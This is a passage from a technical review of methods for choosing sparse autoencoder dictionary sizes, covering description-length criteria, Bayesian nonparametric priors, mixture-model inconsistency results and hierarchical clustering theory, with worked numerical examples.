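| Independent (together in 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Together in 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The third latent lowers $L_0$ in both cases, but it saves bits only when the concepts occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. Choosing dictionaries by description length therefore leads to fewer compounds of this kind than minimising $L_0$.

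However, this result depends on coding the latents separately. If the sender coded them jointly, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, because they convey exactly the same information. That number would be 0.938 when the concepts are independent and 0.848 when they occur together in 5% of inputs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by a requirement they call independent additivity. An explanation $e$ has this property if explaining several latents together amounts to explaining each one alone:

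$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

A dictionary with 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs, so nobody could understand it if the meaning of each latent depended on which others were active. An ordinary SAE satisfies the requirement because its decoder adds up one vector per latent. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but a reader could no longer tell what one latent contributes without checking the rest. The requirement is sensible, but it means the answer in the two-concept example depends partly on what human readers need, not only on the activations.

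Separate coding doesn't always favour separate parts, either. If the three colours and three shapes from earlier are equally common and colour is independent of shape, six latents, each active on a third of inputs, take 5.51 bits in total. Nine compounds, each active on a ninth of inputs, take only 4.53. Separate coding wastes bits because it ignores that nothing is both red and blue. The six-latent dictionary wastes bits this way twice, for colour and for shape, while the compound dictionary does so once. With ten colours and ten shapes, the 100 compounds still take fewer bits than the 20 separate latents, 8.08 compared with 9.38.

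### Strokes, dots and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and $L_0$ and compared those that reached a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error, and added up the number of bits needed to code each latent.

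The description length was lowest at an intermediate size, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs with a higher $L_0$ had latents for dots and small fragments, and most of their bits encoded the values of the many active latents. Wider SAEs with a lower $L_0$ had latents that resembled whole digits from the training set, and needed more bits to specify which latents were active. All these SAEs had the same reconstruction error, so that error alone could not have been used to choose the size that gave strokes.

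Strokes are convincing units for digits, since people draw digits with them. Artificial data also provide some support. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found a dip in a related measure of information when the dictionary had the correct number of features. But the MNIST experiment used pixels rather than a network's activations, so it can't show that the dictionary with the shortest description matches the units a model uses. It also covers only one dataset at one tolerance, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at them.

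### Settings that change the answer

The choice of tolerance can matter more than anything else. Applying the bound to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, with 7 bits per value, gives a rough idea of its effect. Most of these dictionaries have a similar $L_0$, so the larger ones need more bits, and the one needing the fewest bits is always the smallest whose error is acceptable. With a tolerated error of 2.0, that dictionary has 3,072 latents. At 1.5 it has 12,288, and at 1.2 it has 98,304. A proper search would also vary $L_0$ at each size, but someone would still have to set the tolerance.

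*Structuring Sparsity* sets the tolerance by experiment. It rounds the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and measures how well the model still performs three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffer as long as the rounded activations keep 80% of the variance, while depth estimation needs about 90%. This is a good way to avoid an arbitrary tolerance, but it gives the same model different tolerances for different tasks, so the best dictionary may again depend on the task.

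Numerical precision and the coding scheme matter most when two dictionaries have similar description lengths. Suppose a second GPT-2 SAE, with 400,000 latents, reached the same error as the one with 25,000 but needed only 55 active latents instead of 65. By the bound, the smaller dictionary gives the shorter description at 4 bits per value (1,210 bits versus 1,244), but the larger one does at 10 bits per value (1,574 versus 1,600). Ayonrinde and colleagues limit the choice of precision by using the coarsest one that keeps the error within the tolerance.

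The bound also wastes bits by sending the active latents as an ordered list, although their order is irrelevant. *Structuring Sparsity* counts the possible sets instead, which saves 302 bits for the smaller dictionary and 243 for the larger. With the same model and SAEs, the smaller dictionary then has the shorter description after all at 10 bits per value, with 1,298 bits versus 1,331.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to count the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* includes it, at a cost per activation of

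$$\frac{G\,(d-1)}{2N}\,\log_2 N$$

for $G$ single directions in $d$ dimensions and $N$ activations. This charges half of $\log_2 N$ bits for each free parameter, the same price as in the BIC. For 25,000 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, it comes to 191 bits per token if there are a million tokens to send, but only 0.9 if there are 300 million.

Including the dictionary's own length in the description length would rule out a dictionary with a latent for every possible text, but it makes the best size depend on the amount of data. With ten colours and ten shapes, using 100 compounds instead of 20 separate parts saves 1.3 bits per input but requires 80 more directions. In 768 dimensions, the parts would therefore give the shorter total description for datasets of up to about 440,000 inputs, and the compounds would for larger ones. Collecting more text doesn't change which concepts a model uses,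 so at most one of these dictionaries can match those concepts.

*Structuring Sparsity* used its description-length code to compare blocks of different dimensions, not to find one correct width. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions in one design and one to three in another, and the best block dimension fell as the dictionary grew. The researchers trust only the general direction of these results, because the minima were shallow and they tried few values.

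### Short codes and the model's own units

Even with every setting fixed, the shortest description might not use the same parts as the model. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied this in artificial activations with known concepts. They used $L_0$ to measure message length and, like Ayonrinde and colleagues, did not count the dictionary. They proved that requiring each latent to represent a single concept never lowers the minimum message length or error, and often raises one of them.

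In one of their cases, a dictionary has only two latents for three on-off concepts, say "coffee", "cup" and "rain". It could represent "cup" and "rain" and leave out "coffee", or it could replace the "cup" latent with a joint latent for "coffee and cup". If both latents may be active at once, the joint latent gives a lower error whenever cups appear with coffee more often than without it. The dictionary with the joint latent then compresses the activations better, even though they were built from three separate concepts.

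The proof of this condition assumes that the concepts have perpendicular directions and that each latent's direction is a plain sum of some of them. Real activations don't fit these assumptions neatly, so the exact condition may not hold for them.

Mencattini and colleagues also looked for a score that could detect such mixtures in real SAEs. They reasoned that allowing a higher $L_0$ or a larger error should make purer latents possible, so a valid score should tend to improve. None of the nine scores they checked on SAEs for Gemma clearly improved, and the score from automatic descriptions worsened in 89% of comparisons between TopK SAEs. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because training doesn't reward an SAE for using the extra freedom to separate concepts. But it means researchers have no reliable score for checking whether a shorter description has purer latents.

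Activations can also have structure that the model doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its computations use. If coffee and cups usually occur together, a joint latent compresses the activations well even if every later layer uses the two concepts separately. An ordinary description length for activations doesn't depend on those layers. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set on the model's predictions instead of the reconstruction error, but many different dictionaries might still meet it.

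MDL was not designed to find true units. Ramírez and Sapiro explain that it uses a probability model as a tool and "not as a statement about the true nature of the data".

Description length can still help choose between descriptions that score equally on existing measures. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a follow-up post from October 2024, proposes using it when one dictionary offers several equally sparse and accurate explanations of the same activations. Other work has also taken up the wider idea of SAEs as compressors. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, treats the L1 penalty as a limit on how much information the latents may carry.

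### Ranking whole decompositions by complexity

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026), which Ayonrinde co-wrote, proposes counting the bits in a model's mechanism instead of its activations. It describes a model as a diagram of boxes that compute something and wires that connect them. Diagrams that reproduce the model's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance are ranked by complexity, which has three parts: the wiring, the contents of the boxes, and a human-readable explanation of those contents.

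Splitting a box into smaller ones usually makes the contents simpler but adds wires. The best granularity is the point where further splitting would cost more in wiring than it saves in contents. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They charge 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire:

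| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts with an unnecessary connection | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour parts without it | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last diagram is the shortest. It is also the easiest to understand, because a reader can study its two parts separately. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each component matters less than the order of the totals, but these assignments can change the order. If each box or wire took 80 bits, the single box would be the shortest, at 2,288 bits to 2,320. Removing the unnecessary connection would still shorten the description under any assignment, because it saves both wiring and parameters.

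An advantage of this approach over MDL-SAEs is that it counts the full description of the parts, so a huge dictionary still adds to the description length however large the dataset is. It also requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, not just the final output. Researchers can test the reconstruction on altered activations as well as natural ones, which would help expose a single latent that combines two concepts the model uses separately.

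The number of bits needed to explain the parts to a person is much harder to calculate. Gauderis and colleagues accept that it is subjective and that a shorter diagram may contain parts that are harder to interpret. They therefore count a shorter diagram as a better explanation only if it saves more bits than are added by the difficulty of interpreting its parts. They prove that this condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing in advance which decompositions people find easier to interpret, and for dictionaries of different sizes, that is much of what researchers hoped to learn from the criterion.

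## Priors that let the number of features grow with the data

Researchers can use clustering criteria or description lengths to compare candidate sizes and pick one. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) points out that this assumes a single finite description is correct. Bayesian nonparametrics, a branch of statistics, instead assumes that the number of clusters or features has no limit and that any dataset shows only some of them. The researcher chooses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how readily new clusters or features should appear before any data are seen. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which includes updated probabilities for how many clusters or features the data contain.

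### Tables for clusters, dishes for features

The standard prior for clusters is the Dirichlet process, which statisticians often explain as a Chinese restaurant with infinitely many tables. Customers are data points and tables are clusters. When $n$ customers are seated, the next one joins a table of $m$ people with probability $m/(n+\alpha)$ and starts a new table with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth customer starts a new table with probability 1/10 and the millionth with probability one in a million. The expected number of tables after $N$ customers is then the harmonic number

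$$H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

which is about 14 for a million customers. The order in which customers arrive doesn't matter, because the probability of a seating plan depends only on the sizes of its tables. To cluster real data, a researcher also needs a distribution for the points within each cluster, such as a bell curve. The combination is a Dirichlet process mixture, and each bell curve is one of its components.

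A customer sits at only one table, so this prior can't describe a French question as both French and a question. The Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani developed for such cases, replaces tables with dishes and lets each customer take several. The first customer takes $\alpha$ dishes on average. The $n$th customer takes each existing dish with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then takes $\alpha/n$ new dishes on average. In a dictionary, the customers are inputs and the dishes are features. Every customer takes $\alpha$ dishes on average, so $\alpha$ corresponds to L0.

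Adding up the new dishes gives an expected total of $\alpha H_N$. With $\alpha = 10$, this comes to about 144 features after a million inputs and 213 after a billion.

Stick-breaking constructs the same prior without the customers. It starts with a stick of length one and repeatedly cuts it, each time keeping a random fraction that averages $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The length that remains after each cut is the probability of the next feature. With $\alpha = 10$, the $k$th feature has an expected probability of $(10/11)^k$. These expected probabilities add up to 10, the average number of features per input. The 144th is about one in a million, and most features after it won't appear in a million inputs. For the Dirichlet process, the pieces cut off are the cluster probabilities, which add up to one because each point belongs to exactly one cluster.

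### Faster growth for language

Logarithmic growth looks too slow for language models. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, mostly with about 43 latents active at a time. With those figures, the buffet process would predict about 860 features, but reconstruction was still improving at 98,304 latents. Data can override a prior, but this one would start far from what researchers see. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich added a second parameter that lets researchers set the number of features per input and the total separately, but the total still grows only logarithmically.

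The Pitman–Yor process speeds up the growth of clusters. It subtracts a discount $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, from the head count of every occupied table and adds the total to the chance of a new table. The number of tables then grows roughly as $N^\sigma$. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, made a similar change to the buffet, which gives it three parameters: $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and a concentration $c$ that affects how many customers share a dish. With $\alpha = 10$ and $c = 1$, the expected number of features is:

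| | After a million inputs | After a billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0$ | 144 | 213 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 22,500 | 714,000 |

Teh and Görür fitted both versions to messages from 20 internet newsgroups, treating each message as a customer and each distinct word as a dish. The best $\sigma$ averaged 0.47, and this power-law version matched the growth of the vocabulary and the number of rare words much better than the version with $\sigma = 0$. Its advantage was smaller in guessing which newsgroup a message came from, where it was right 79.9% of the time and the other version 78.7%. With three times as much training text, both scored 85.5%.

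The right $\sigma$ for a model's internal features could be quite different from the one for words. Under this prior, the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to about $i^{-1/\sigma}$. Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues suggested for the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, is the limit as $\sigma$ approaches 1, where the number of features grows almost in proportion to the data. Going from a million inputs to a billion multiplies the number of features by about 32 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by about 500 if it is 0.9. A researcher who uses this prior to avoid choosing a dictionary size still has to choose or estimate $\sigma$, which matters just as much.

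In all of these versions, the number of dishes per customer (features per input) follows a Poisson distribution, not a power law. With an average of 43, almost every input would have between 23 and 63 features, so inputs much simpler or more complicated than the rest would be rare.

### Tiny clusters that never disappear

Many researchers have used Dirichlet process mixtures to count groups. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) describe a genetics program that estimates how many populations a sample of organisms comes from. Its developers demonstrated it on 216 impalas, whose species has two subspecies, and biologists have since used it on other organisms, including avocados and geckos. The program reports the posterior for the number of clusters in the sample, and users take this as an estimate of the true number of populations.

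The posterior should concentrate on the true number of components as the sample grows, a property called consistency. Miller and Harrison proved that Dirichlet process and Pitman–Yor process mixtures with fixed parameters generally lack it. Their result covers Gaussian components and many other kinds, even when the data come from a finite number of components of exactly the assumed shape.

*A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) gives the simplest case, in which every point comes from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model uses bell curves of the correct width and must infer how many there are. As the number of points grows, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to zero.

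With $\alpha = 1$, the prior makes splitting off any particular point about $n$ times less probable than putting all $n$ points in one cluster. But any of the $n$ points could be split off, so together these splits are about as probable as the single cluster, however large $n$ is.

The data don't correct this. A point at 0 fits a cluster of its own only 0.71 times as well as it fits the large one, because the location of a new cluster is uncertain, but a point three standard deviations out fits its own cluster 6.7 times as well. This ratio averages 1 over all the points.

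Small clusters of other sizes add to the problem. All the ways to split off $k$ points together have about $1/k$ times the prior probability of the single cluster. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the alternatives eventually outweigh the correct single cluster. In a simulation with four true components, a typical result had four large clusters and two tiny ones.

Miller and Harrison see this as a misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them. The mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data very well, but an extra component with a tiny weight hardly changes that distribution, so a good fit is weak evidence of how many components there are. How much the problem matters for a dataset of ordinary size is also unclear. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that nobody knows how fast the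 posterior moves away from the truth, and that the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more.

### Components with slightly the wrong shape

One approach is to assume a finite number of components and put a prior on that number that gives every whole number some probability. Miller and Harrison recommend this, and the posterior converges to the true number if the components have exactly the assumed shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if that shape is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of each finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow.

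Suppose all the data come from one slightly lopsided group, and a second bell curve would raise the log-likelihood by 0.001 per point. The second curve adds three parameters: a mean, a width and a weight. Under the BIC, adding it improves the score once there are more than about 14,000 points. There is still only one group, but the sample is now large enough to show that a single bell curve doesn't quite fit its shape. More data will eventually justify a third curve and then a fourth.

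The general proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. If the truth is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, every mixture with at most $k$ components stays some minimum distance away from it, while larger mixtures can come as close as we like. The posterior probability of each $k$ therefore goes to zero as the data grows. Setting a maximum number of components doesn't help, because the posterior typically concentrates on that maximum.

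Cai and colleagues also fitted mixtures of bell curves to gene-expression data from mouse brain cells and human lung tissue. At any one sample size, the posterior seemed to settle on a definite number of groups, but that number grew with the sample size. Someone with a single dataset would have seen no sign of this growth.

### Two repairs and their limits

Miller and Harrison held $\alpha$ fixed, but researchers often give it a prior and estimate it from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this can restore consistency. Each additional cluster multiplies a partition's prior probability by $\alpha$, and the posterior for $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so spurious clusters become less and less probable. Their main theorem requires components that have the assumed shape, cover a limited range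 and don't overlap, which excludes ordinary overlapping bell curves. Even under these conditions, the mixture is inconsistent if $\alpha$ is fixed, so it is the prior on $\alpha$ that restores consistency.

Another repair corrects the number of components after the model has been fitted. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019), in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling*, take a sample from the posterior, merge components that are close together, discard those with very small weights, and merge again. They prove that this recovers the true number, again provided that the components have the assumed shape. If they don't, the mixture that best fits the data may have infinitely many components, leaving no finite number to recover.

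Even when the model assumes the right shape for its components, convergence can be extremely slow. For bell curves of known width under a nonparametric prior, the bound on the error in the estimated components shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of data points. Halving that bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a million to $10^{24}$.

*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the inconsistency results to a wider family of priors. According to the paper, finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components are hard to compute when that number is large, as it would be for a dictionary. Guha and colleagues suggest using a prior on the number of components when that number is small and of real interest, and a nonparametric prior when it is large or has no clear meaning.

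### What more data would add to a dictionary

All of these models describe growth in the number of features seen so far. A language model's weights don't change when researchers run more text through it, so more text can only reveal features the model already has. If that list of features is finite, as Peng and colleagues suppose, growth should eventually stop, though perhaps only after more text than anyone will collect. Until then, the right dictionary size depends on the corpus. A billion tokens support more latents than a million do, and legal text supports different latents from code.

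Some of the growth may have nothing to do with new features, because the SAE models an activation only approximately, as a sum of a few fixed directions plus an error with no structure. Curved manifolds don't fit that model, and no finite dictionary with one active latent can reproduce a circle exactly. Cai and colleagues proved their theorem for mixtures, not dictionaries, but the reasoning suggests that a method that weighs better fit against a fixed penalty per latent will keep adding latents as the data grow, whether they represent rare concepts or make up for the wrong shape. We can't tell which from the number of latents. Stitching helps a little, since it separates latents that supply missing information from finer versions of existing ones, but a latent that corrects an error in shape could look novel too.

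The parallel between the tiny spurious clusters and rare SAE latents is less certain. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents often appear in only one of several training runs. However, Miller and Harrison's mechanism depends on a prior that ordinary SAEs don't have, so their theorem doesn't show that these latents are spurious.

### A price for each dictionary entry

Liang, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor & Transform*, used the buffet process on a closely related problem. They wanted to compress the table of vectors that a language model or recommender system stores for its vocabulary. Their method writes each word's vector as a sparse sum of shared vectors called anchors, much as an SAE writes an activation as a sum of decoder directions. A buffet-process prior allows an unlimited number of anchors, but computing its posterior for a neural network would be very expensive.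 They therefore considered the limit in which the noise in the model's predictions shrinks to zero and adjusted the prior's parameters at the same time. The problem then reduces to minimising

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda_2 \lVert T \rVert_0 + (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\, K$$

where $\lVert T \rVert_0$ counts how many times words use anchors and $K$ is the number of anchors. Training starts with 10 anchors and adds or removes some after each pass through the data, depending on how this total changes on held-out examples.

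Liang and colleagues describe this as learning the best number of anchors automatically, but the researcher still sets $\lambda_1$, which determines the penalty for each anchor. Different values give different trade-offs between accuracy and size. The researcher therefore has to choose a penalty instead of a number of anchors, though the penalty may be easier to keep constant across datasets.

A fixed penalty for each dictionary entry also wouldn't prevent compounds if we used the same objective for an SAE. As with a description length that includes the dictionary, the penalty for the extra entries applies only once, while the benefit of having fewer active latents grows with every input, so a large enough dataset would favour the compounds.

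### Adding noise to the latents

Variational SAEs are meant to control granularity through noise instead of the number of latents. The encoder gives each latent a normal distribution, and training samples the latent's value from it. The loss penalizes distributions that differ from a standard normal. Noise limits how much information a latent can carry, so it should blur the finest distinctions first and leave more general latents. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on a one-layer language model, using 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time.

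Baker and Li found that the public version of the method keeps the width of the bell curves fixed and never draws random values. Its penalty then reduces to half the sum of the latents' squared values, which doesn't favour general latents. One latent with a value of 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while two identical latents with values of 0.5 add only 0.25 together, so if anything the penalty favours duplicates. Once they had matched five details of the implementation, Baker and Li found no difference between this version and a TopK SAE with the same penalty.

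An ordinary TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in its reconstruction, but adding the noise reduced this to 75% at the lowest noise setting tested and 25% at the highest. The method adds the noise before it selects the largest latents, and even the smallest noise it allows is far larger than the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out. In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped only slightly more than random sets would.

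This is good evidence against adding noise before a TopK selection, though it comes from one small model at one dictionary size. It is only weak evidence about nonparametric priors, because the number of latents was fixed. Baker and Li suggest trying a prior that gives each latent a positive probability of being exactly zero. That would be closer to the buffet process, which determines whether a feature is present before its strength is set.

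### Latents as topics

Another line of work connects SAEs to topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, fixes the number of topics in advance and treats each topic as a distribution over words. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) adapts it to embeddings by treating each embedding as a sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one topic, plus noise. Under certain assumptions, the most probable topic strengths for an embedding are those that minimise the SAE loss with an L1 penalty.

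They conclude that latents are better understood as themes than as single mechanisms that researchers can use to steer a model. The derivation only weakly supports this, because any model with Gaussian noise and independent, exponentially distributed strengths leads to the same loss. The directions could equally be the indivisible atoms of Peng and colleagues. The derivation also assumes a fixed number of topics, so it doesn't help researchers choose a dictionary size.

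Their practical method resembles the merging step of Guha and colleagues, but it doesn't aim to find a true number of topics. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents, worked out which words go with each latent, and grouped latents with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. To test the topics, they showed a language model five of a topic's main words and one from another topic, and asked it to pick the word that didn't belong. Averaged over five text collections, it succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, compared with 17% for guessing. The method scored better than eight other topic models at every size tested. Its score fell gradually as the number of topics rose, with no sign of a natural stopping point. Users can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE.

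## Hierarchical clustering: keeping every level instead of choosing one

Hierarchical clustering can group narrow latents into broader topics by merging them step by step and recording every merge. The result is a tree with single latents at the bottom, one group containing all of them at the top, and every intermediate level in between. We don't have to choose a number of groups to build it. Some SAEs learn a hierarchy during training, but researchers can also build one afterwards from any items whose similarity they can measure.

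### Building a tree from the bottom up

Single linkage is one form of agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. If we let it run until everything has joined, the result is a dendrogram, a tree in which the height of each join is the distance at which the clusters merged. While single linkage goes by the closest members of two clusters, complete linkage goes by their furthest members and average linkage by the average over all pairs. For the six houses at 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 51 kilometres, the joins have these heights:

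| | Each pair forms | The first two pairs merge | All six houses merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 1 | 9 | 39 |
| Average linkage | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| Complete linkage | 1 | 11 | 51 |

All three methods give a tree of the same shape. The earlier criteria gave different answers about whether there are two clusters or three, and the tree contains both groupings.

### Three axioms and one method

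Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, proved that single linkage is the only hierarchical method that meets three axioms:

- **Two points.** If a dataset has only two points, they merge at a height equal to their distance.
- **Shrinking.** If we map one dataset into another without increasing any distance, no two points merge at a greater height than before. The map may send several points to the same place.
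- **No early merging.** No two points merge at a height below the smallest distance in the dataset.

Kleinberg showed that no method returning a single partition can meet his three requirements, but exactly one method that returns a tree meets the axioms here.

In the house example, the houses at 11 and 50 are 39 kilometres apart. They form a two-point dataset that we can place inside the larger one, so the first two axioms force them to merge at 39 or below. The same argument applies to every shorter step along the road, so all six houses must be together by 39. The far pair can't join the other four any earlier. If we collapse the first four houses into one point and the last two into another, no distance increases, and the two points are 39 kilometres apart. The third axiom stops these points from merging below 39, and the shrinking axiom extends this limit to the original houses.

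Complete linkage breaks the shrinking axiom. Suppose that A and C are 3 kilometres apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and B are 5 apart. A and C merge first, at 3. If the distance between A and B shrinks to 2 and the other distances stay the same, A and B merge first, and C joins them at 4. A and C now merge later, although no distance has grown.

This may not be a fault, because C arguably looks more like an outsider once A and B are close together. Kleinberg's critics made a similar objection to his consistency requirement, and anyone who accepts that objection has little reason to accept the shrinking axiom.

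Another advantage of single linkage is stability. Carlsson and Mémoli proved that if no distance changes by more than some amount, no merging height does either. With complete linkage, a small change in distance can change a merging height by much more. In their version of it, which merges all tied clusters at once, three points at 0, 1 and 2 all merge at a height of 1. If the point at 2 moves very slightly to the right, it doesn't join the others until a height of just over 2.

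Single linkage has a weakness called chaining. A thousand houses spaced one kilometre apart along a road all merge at a height of 1, exactly as if every house were one kilometre from every other, so the tree doesn't show that the two ends of the road are 999 kilometres apart. For latents that tile a curve, such as temperature, joining the whole chain may be what we want. But a chain of similar latents could also join physics to law through engineering and business. Carlsson and Mémoli note that practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage because of chaining, despite the weaker theoretical properties of those methods, and suggest that a good method should take the density of the points into account.

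### A true tree to estimate

The statistician John Hartigan used density to define what a cluster tree should recover. Suppose the data come from a probability density $f$, which is high where points are common. For a threshold $\lambda$, the clusters are the connected regions where

$$f(x) \ge \lambda$$

We can picture the density as a landscape partly under water. When the water is high, only the highest peaks are islands. As it falls, more islands appear, and existing ones grow and join. The cluster tree records every island at every water level, and its leaves are the peaks. The cluster tree depends only on the density, so the tree an algorithm produces can be correct or incorrect.

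Hartigan's standard of consistency applies to any two separate regions where the data's density exceeds the same level. As the sample grows, the smallest cluster in the estimated tree that contains all the sample points from one region should almost certainly not overlap with the corresponding cluster for the other. Single linkage meets this standard in one dimension but not in two or more. In higher dimensions, by the time it has joined every point in one region, including the outlying ones, it may well have followed a chain of points across the sparse gap into the other.

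Chaudhuri and Dasgupta solved this with a more robust version of single linkage in *Rates of convergence for the cluster tree* (2010). At each distance $r$, it ignores any point that has fewer than $k$ sample points within $r$, counting the point itself. It then links remaining points within $\alpha r$ of each other and takes the connected groups as clusters. Stray points between dense regions have few neighbours, so they can't connect them until $r$ is large. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary single linkage. The proof of consistency uses an $\alpha$ between about 1.4 and 2, and a $k$ that grows with the number of dimensions and the logarithm of the sample size.

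Consistency guarantees a correct result only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the amount needed in practice can be enormous. If the gap between two clusters has width $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the required sample grows roughly as $1/\sigma^d$, and Chaudhuri and Dasgupta proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. Rinaldo, Singh, Wasserman and colleagues showed that for data on or near a smooth surface, only the dimension of the surface matters, not that of the space around it. But activations that combine 40 features of independently varying strength still vary in about 40 dimensions, so halving the gap would require about a trillion times as many activations.

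Hartigan's standard also allows extra branches. An estimated tree can separate all the true clusters and still split some of them where the density has no real dip. *Beyond Hartigan Consistency* (2015) therefore proposes a stronger standard, and *Consistent procedures for cluster tree estimation and pruning* (2014) deals with removing false branches. The finest levels of a tree are usually the least reliable because they are estimated from the fewest points.

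Even a perfect cluster tree would describe only how often different activations occur. A model could still use concepts that don't correspond to any peak in the density of activations.

### A cost for whole trees

Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, took another approach and gave every possible tree a score. A good tree should separate similar items as far down as possible. For each pair of items $i$ and $j$ with similarity $w_{ij}$, find the smallest branch that contains both and count its leaves. The cost of the tree $T$ is

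$$\text{cost}(T) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \times \text{leaves under the lowest common ancestor of } i \text{ and } j$$

Suppose four items form two natural pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 across them. The natural tree first separates the two pairs. The items in each pair meet in a branch with two leaves, so the two pairs together contribute $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ to the cost. The four cross-pairs meet only at the top and contribute $4 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$, for a total of 5.6. A crossed tree, which puts one item from each natural pair in each branch, has a total cost of 9.2, because the items in each natural pair now meet only at the top. A lopsided tree that starts with one natural pair and adds the other two items one at a time has a total cost of 7.4.

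Dasgupta also tested the cost function on random networks with two hidden groups, where links are more common within groups than between them. The tree that minimizes this function separates the groups almost perfectly when the network is large.

However, this cost gives no reason to stop splitting. If four items are all equally similar, with a similarity of 1, every binary tree has a cost of 20, while a flat tree with all four items directly under the root has a cost of 24. The binary trees correctly tie, since no pairing is better than another, but splitting the group into arbitrary pairs still has a lower cost than leaving it whole.

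Finding the lowest-cost tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every dataset. Dasgupta proposed building a tree from the top down, at each step looking for the split with the least similarity between its two sides, relative to the product of their sizes. *Hierarchical Clustering* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and colleagues, 2017) proves that, with the best known method for finding such splits, the tree's cost for $n$ items is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$ times the minimum. The paper also cites proofs that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum.

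They then asked which other cost functions would be reasonable. Suppose the similarities come from a tree, so that each pair's similarity is a number attached to its lowest common ancestor, and these numbers never fall as we move down. They call a cost function admissible if, for all such data, the lowest-cost trees are exactly the ones that could have generated the similarities. They considered cost functions that multiply the similarity cut at each split by a function $g(a,b)$ of the two sides' sizes. Such a cost function is admissible if and only if $g$ is symmetric, $g$ increases with the two sizes, and all binary trees have the same cost when all items are equally similar. Dasgupta's cost function, which uses $g = a + b$, is admissible. Using $(a + b)^2$ instead fails the third condition, because lopsided trees would then have a lower cost than balanced ones.

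Ando and Tsukuba (2026), in *Characterizing Admissible Objective Functions for Hierarchical Clustering*, found a family of admissible costs, including $g = 2(a+b)^2 - ab$. Admissible costs can rank hierarchies differently when the data don't come from a tree. Take four items in a row, with similarities of 3, 1.9 and 1 between neighbours and 0 otherwise. Dasgupta's cost is lower for grouping the items into two neighbouring pairs (15.6) than for adding them one at a time from the left (15.7). Using $g$ reverses the order, with 81.2 for the pairs and 80.4 for the alternative.

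These differences are small. Cohen-Addad and colleagues showed that the common linkage methods all recover a correct tree when the data come from one. If several methods give very different trees for the same latents, the latents may not form a tree.

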